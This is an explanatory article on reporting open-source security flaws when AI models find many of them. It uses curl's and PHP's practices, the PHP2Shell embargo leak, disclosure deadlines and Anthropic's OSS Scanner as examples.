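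Strictness can go wrong, especially with libraries, because the maintainers don't know how other programs use their code. Stenberg acknowledges this, saying that the team grades a flaw from curl's point of view and that an affected user might grade it differently. For example, a car's software might use a combination of options that nobody would type by hand.

Attackers can also combine flaws. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable memory addresses so that attackers don't know which addresses to target. In the September use-after-free, curl also sent the server some of its internal addresses, a leak that Stenberg calls crucial to the attack. If the leak had been a separate bug, a maintainer could easily have dismissed it as harmless, and an attacker could have kept it to use with a flaw found later.

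Another concern is that maintainers' workload may affect what they count as a vulnerability. Curl raised its standard while its maintainers were overwhelmed, and Stenberg openly argues that they cannot treat every minor discrepancy as a vulnerability. But the danger of a flaw doesn't depend on how many other reports came in that month. Under the higher standard, a user who installs only security updates might keep running software with a flaw that would have received a CVE in 2025.

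*Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 250 bounty reports without a CVE and found a valid reason for its absence in only 24. One invalid reason was that the flaw affected only earlier versions. The study concludes that maintainers' personal thresholds can keep flaws out of the databases that others rely on. However, its findings tell us more about whether maintainers file CVEs than about how well they judge flaws, since they treat a CVE as a bigger acknowledgement than accepting a report and paying for it.

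The reporter's reputation may also affect the outcome. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in 25% the reporter with the lower reputation did. In one pair, two people reported the same weakness on different websites. One company fixed it after hearing from a well-known reporter, while Kubernetes told the other reporter that no sensitive action was at risk. Both decisions may have been right because the websites were different, so the study shows a pattern but doesn't prove bias.

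A strict standard for what counts as a security problem does the least harm when the project fixes the bug anyway and explains its decision in public. Curl does both, though 11 of the bugs from the November batch were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Many projects are less open, which gives a reporter more reason to argue that a bug is a security problem.

### Arguing for a grade

A new report in curl's public issue tracker starts with a label meaning that the team has yet to assess it. The team later replaces that label with a grade of "none", "low" or "medium". Anyone may comment, and the team promises to reconsider a grade if someone makes a convincing argument against it.

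The most convincing arguments about severity supply a missing fact. In the email-address example, the US vulnerability database scored the flaw 3.5 and Huntr scored it 8.1, because Huntr's score included an account takeover that the reporter had not claimed. A reporter who believes a takeover is possible should try it on a test installation and describe the result. The same approach works for a flaw that a tool has underrated. For the kernel fault that Syzkaller labelled an improper read, the reporter would show that the program goes on to write to the same place.

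Feng and colleagues suggest a structure for the rest of the report. The reporter states which component has the flaw, whose permissions it runs with, who controls the input, and which settings, accounts or user actions the attack needs. The reporter then states what the attacker can do immediately after using the flaw and what the test showed, and lists further consequences and unknowns separately. The evidence for this structure is limited, because the researchers tried it on only four reports and had a model fill it in. They also warn that it shows dishonest reporters where to exaggerate.

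Disputing one of the eight answers behind a CVSS score is more useful than disputing the score itself. People often disagree about where the attacker has to be when the flaw is in a library, because that depends on the program that calls it. The CVSS user guide recommends assuming a reasonable worst case. In one of the four reports, the assessors at the US database had assumed a caller that was open to the network. A reporter can settle the question by naming a real application that passes outside data to the faulty function, or concede the point by saying that a search found none.

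## Checking that it is new, and sending the report

A finding can be real, serious and correctly graded but still useless to the maintainers because somebody has already reported it. This happens often now that many people run the same few models on the same popular programs.

Several groups found the same two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. A researcher at the security company Calif reported them on 11 August 2026. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them while auditing PHP. One of the two had already come up in an outside audit in 2024, so at least five groups found that flaw.

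Maintainers complain about duplicate reports more often than they count them. The kernel's security team says only that several people often find the same bug on the same day. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), a short guide for reporters, Stenberg warns that the team receiving a report may have already seen the same flaw seven times.

The more easily a model finds a flaw, the more likely it is that someone else has already found it. As a rough estimate, if one run of a model has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, and *n* other people have each done one run on the same code, the chance that at least one of them has found it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. OpenAI's o3 found Sean Heelan's kernel flaw in 8 runs out of 100. If twenty other people had each tried once, the chance that at least one of them had found it would be 81%. For a flaw that turns up in half of all runs, four other people are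 enough to make it 94%. A finding that appeared on the first attempt therefore needs the most careful check for earlier reports. Duplicates should be rarer in obscure projects, because few people search them.

Duplicates also arrive in clusters. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new CVEs and their fixes, an "army" of researchers gives the details to models and has them look for similar mistakes nearby. People who do this in the same week will tend to report the same mistakes.

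A team that logged its duplicates could use them to estimate how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one searcher reports 40 flaws and another reports 50, and 20 flaws are on both lists. Biologists estimate fish populations by catching fish, marking them and catching again. The same method puts the total number of flaws at 40 × 50 / 20 = 100, which leaves about 30 that neither searcher found. The true number is probably higher if both used similar models, because similar models tend to miss the same flaws.

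### Looking for an earlier report

To help find out whether a flaw is new, the checker runs the reproducer on the latest release and on the newest development source. If the flaw appears only in the release, the maintainers have probably fixed it for the next version. If it appears only in the development source, the curl team doesn't treat it as a vulnerability, because they promise security only for releases, but it is still worth an ordinary bug report.

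If the fault appears in both, the next step is to search the project's open and closed issues, proposed code changes, published advisories, and rejected reports. Curl's team publishes every report, valid or not, after dealing with it, so a reporter can check whether the team has already rejected the same claim.

Searching for the file and the function works better than searching for words like "overflow" or "security", because maintainers often fix flaws quietly. An older version of curl's *Reporting vulnerabilities* told developers not to mention in their notes that a fix was security-related until the public announcement.

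No outsider can search reports that are still private, so a careful reporter will sometimes send a duplicate anyway.

A known bug may also deserve a second report if the reporter can prove it is worse than people thought. PHP's developers knew about one of the two flaws in 2024 but had no evidence that an attacker could use it to run code. They disagreed about how to fix it without breaking existing software, and the work stopped and restarted for months. The August 2026 reports included that evidence, and the fix became the top priority. The second report should name the earlier one and say what is new.

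### Finding the first affected version

Maintainers also need to know when a flaw entered the code, because the advisory has to tell users which versions are affected. Stenberg suggests that reporters find this by bisecting, which means testing the version halfway between one that has the flaw and one that doesn't, then repeating on whichever half contains the change that introduced it. Each test halves the range, so 12 tests are enough for about 4,000 changes.

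Bisecting goes wrong when a fault appears only sometimes, because a single missed failure sends the search into the wrong half. If a fault shows up in one run out of 20, running a version 59 times gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if six of the twelve versions contain the fault, the chance of seeing it in all six is only 74%. With 135 runs per version, it is over 99%.

The report should give both the first version that contains the mistake and the first version in which anyone has triggered the fault, because the mistake may be older. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, traces the PHP mistake back to version 5.3 but has not seen a working attack on versions that old. People passing on rumours about the flaws confused the two. One security company's list of affected versions included PHP 6, which the project never released.

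### What goes into the report

Stenberg wants the report to open with a paragraph that a person has written, explaining in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it leads to. For the weather program that never checks the length of a city name, it might read:

> The program copies the city name from a downloaded forecast into a space for 100 letters without checking its length. Anyone who controls the forecast server can send a longer name and overwrite the program's memory. In version 2.3, a name of 5,000 letters crashes it every time. I have not tried to do more than crash the program.

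Stenberg calls this paragraph a reality check. A reporter who can't write it doesn't yet understand the flaw, and should work it out before sending anything. To write the second sentence of the example, the reporter has to know who supplies the city name. Checking may show that the name only ever comes from the user's own search box, which makes the finding an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw.

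The test depends on the reporter's honesty, since they could paste in an opening written by a model. A reporter can also understand a claim and still be wrong. Even then, a short opening helps. If a maintainer reads in the first two sentences that curl wrongly refuses something, they can reply at once that curl is supposed to refuse it. Finding the same mistake on line 200 of a long report takes much longer.

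Stenberg's main complaint about reports written by models is their length. He says they run to hundreds of lines even when the problem is simple, and often explain it several times. He doesn't object to a long machine-written report if it begins with an introduction written by a person.

The rest of his guide is about reducing the maintainers' work. The reproducer should be a script or source code that the team can build and run without anything else. The report should name the exact version and include a proposed patch if possible. A patch that gets only 80% of the way still helps the team see what the reporter means. In Anthropic's November batch to curl, some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. A reporter should therefore say whether the patch has passed the project's own tests, especially if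 a model wrote it.

The reporter then has to stay available for days, weeks or sometimes months. Curl's team wants to discuss the severity with the reporter, agree on the fix, and have the reporter check that the advisory matches what they found. Someone who sends a hundred findings to fifty projects can't do this for all of them, which is a good reason to send fewer.

### Each project's rules

Projects differ in how they accept reports. Curl's team refuses vulnerability reports by email because it loses track of them and can't easily publish them afterwards, but the kernel's developers want an email. Google's open-source bounty is still closed to reports of flaws in the software itself.

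The rules also change often. For example, curl's changed four times in 2026. A reporter, or a program that sends reports automatically, should read the current rules before sending each report.

Projects have mostly stopped relying on reporters to say whether they used AI. Curl's team tried that in 2025, but people soon stopped admitting it. In its current disclosure policy, the team doesn't ask about AI use, but it does ask people to write "briefly and clearly in your own human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. The team would learn little from asking about AI use, since Stenberg says all of the hundreds of reports it received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

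Other projects, such as the Linux kernel and Nextcloud, ask for tested findings. PHP's security team promises not to give a verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce it (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The team is made up of volunteers and paid contractors, so a report without a working test takes up a good deal of a member's time.

When one person has many findings for the same project, Stenberg considers it polite to ask how the team wants them, such as in separate reports, in one list, or a few at a time. When Anthropic's 45 findings arrived together, he filed them one by one in the public tracker over several days, to soften the effect on his colleagues.

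### Reporting in public

Under coordinated disclosure, reports stay private until a fix exists. Curl ended this practice for most reports on 26 October 2026. Reporters now file flaws of low or medium severity in the public issue tracker, and only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Anyone unsure of the severity may start on HackerOne, where the team can usually settle it quickly. Over the last few years, the team could soon tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

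Stenberg gives the reasons on the blog that also carries *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers were close to the limit of what they could handle and saw no end to the reports. Working in public doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets more people share it. They can help judge the claim, write the advisory, find the first affected version and look for related mistakes before the release. Previously, outsiders began looking for related mistakes only after the announcement, so the team received them as another round of reports.

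The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have a fixed version. Curl normally releases every eight weeks, so a flaw reported just after a release could be public for almost two months before users get the fix. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but unavoidable, and limits the rule to flaws that are "not terrible".

Curl's team reserves a CVE number immediately but sends the details to the central database only on release day. Companies that rely on automatic alerts from the database therefore hear about the flaw later than people who watch the tracker, which puts them at a slightly greater disadvantage.

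Stenberg isn't worried that someone will file a serious flaw in public by mistake, since both people and models usually overrate severity. But a severity grade reflects what people can demonstrate at the time. In 2024, PHP's developers knew of no way to exploit their bug, but two years later Calif's team, with the help of AI, had working exploits for it. If a flaw is filed in a public tracker because it seems minor, anyone can later use a newer model to look for a way to exploit it.

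This matters more when a project is slow to fix flaws. Curl's team works on public flaws immediately and ships fixes within weeks, which leaves little time for a better model to come along. The same rule would have been dangerous for PHP, where the fix stalled for most of two years.

### How the PHP secret got out

PHP's developers handled the August reports privately, but information leaked shortly before they finished. The leak became known as PHP2Shell, after an attack tool that appeared in screenshots. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

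| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reported the flaws |
| 27 August | PHP's team opened an advisory for the main flaw, crediting four reporters |
| 25 September | A developer proposed a fix |
| 17 October | The first attack attempts took place |
| 18 October | The developers finished the fix |
| 20 October | Screenshots and a video spread online |
| 21 October | PHP released the fixed versions, a day early |

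Several people broke the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy. Someone posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots were circulating before the post came down. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user had not known about any restrictions. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Finally, the PHP Foundation says, the software company Chainguard published files containing the fix before the official release, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about this.

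A flaw is harder to keep secret when more organisations know about it. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 39%. PHP's fix touched 390 files, and distributors needed it in advance to prepare their own packages, so it was hardly possible to tell only a few people. Curl limits this risk by telling Linux distributors about an undisclosed flaw no more than seven days before the release.

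*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to 17 October, three days before the flaws were leaked in a public forum post, so secrecy had begun to fail before the leak. The attackers may have heard of the flaws from someone who already knew about them, or found them independently, which is plausible because so many others had.

The leak also led to bad advice. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about how serious the main flaw was but wrong about most details. The most repeated tip was to switch off a particular setting, which helped only against the other flaw. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the official advisory's first recommendation for people who couldn't update at once. A project can prepare for leaks. Curl's policy, for example, lists a broken embargo among the reasons to declare a major incident, and the team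 then names one person to speak for it and another to lead the technical work.

Owners took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a routine patch that became an emergency. But nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

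Luckily, PHP's developers had finished the fix two days before the leak, so they only had to release it early. A leak in early September would have left most of the web exposed for weeks without a patch. Many servers will stay exposed because the project no longer supports versions older than 8.2. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

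### The 90-day window

Many researchers give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw. The deadline keeps maintainers from ignoring a report indefinitely and gives them time to write and test a fix. PHP's developers treated the fix for the flaw Calif reported as urgent throughout, and they still took 71 days from the report to release it, so a much shorter deadline would have been unreasonable.

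But the window protects users only while nobody hostile knows the flaw, and models make it likelier that somebody else will find it. Suppose that other people find a particular flaw independently, on average once every *m* days. Then the chance that nobody else has found it after *t* days is

chance of still being the only finder = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If someone else finds the flaw every 30 days on average, the chance that nobody else has found it is 79% after a week and 5% after 90 days. Most finders are not criminals. If one in ten is, the chance that a criminal has found the flaw is 2% after a week and 26% after 90 days. The 30 days and the one in ten are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either.

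These figures are a reason to fix flaws faster, but not to publish them sooner. Publishing without a fix reveals the flaw to every attacker at once, which is worse than a 26% chance that one of them has it. The kernel's rule that a bug found with AI counts as already public follows the same reasoning, but reporters hold back the reproducer, so an attacker who reads the report still has some work to do.

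Anthropic publishes its findings in stages. Before it reports a flaw to the maintainers, its public ledger shows only a hash. Once it has sent the report, it adds the severity grades and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

### Sending unchecked findings in bulk

All the checks so far are for findings that the maintainers have not asked for. If they have asked, they may do some or all of the checking themselves, as Mozilla did with the Firefox crashes.

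Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, OSS Scanner, is a standing arrangement of this kind. A maintainer applies by proposing a change to the service's public repository, as one of curl's did in late October. If Anthropic accepts the project, it scans the code repeatedly on its own computers and emails the findings to the maintainers. No outside firm checks the findings first, so the maintainers should expect some false positives and have to do the triage themselves. The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that fuzzes open-source programs.

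Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model it uses or how often it repeats its searches. Without that information, a project can't predict how many findings will come or when. Curl received its first batch about a week after joining, and the claimed vulnerabilities alone equaled about a month of reports at its May rate.

The reports also came by email, which curl's own rules exclude. Stenberg had to turn them into separate public issues with "a little scripting and lots of manual fiddling". A project that joins such a service would benefit from agreeing beforehand on the format, a weekly maximum and the lowest severity it wants to hear about. Stenberg's doubts about staying in the programme concern that severity threshold.

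Stenberg also points out that refusing wouldn't have kept the findings away, because other people with capable models would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. A single delivery from one sender at least avoids duplicates among those findings.

One project's agreement to accept unchecked reports doesn't extend to other projects. Anthropic's tally doesn't separate the unchecked reports that maintainers had asked for from those they hadn't. Someone with many findings and no such agreement can follow Stenberg's advice and send one fully checked finding, then ask how the team would like to receive the rest.
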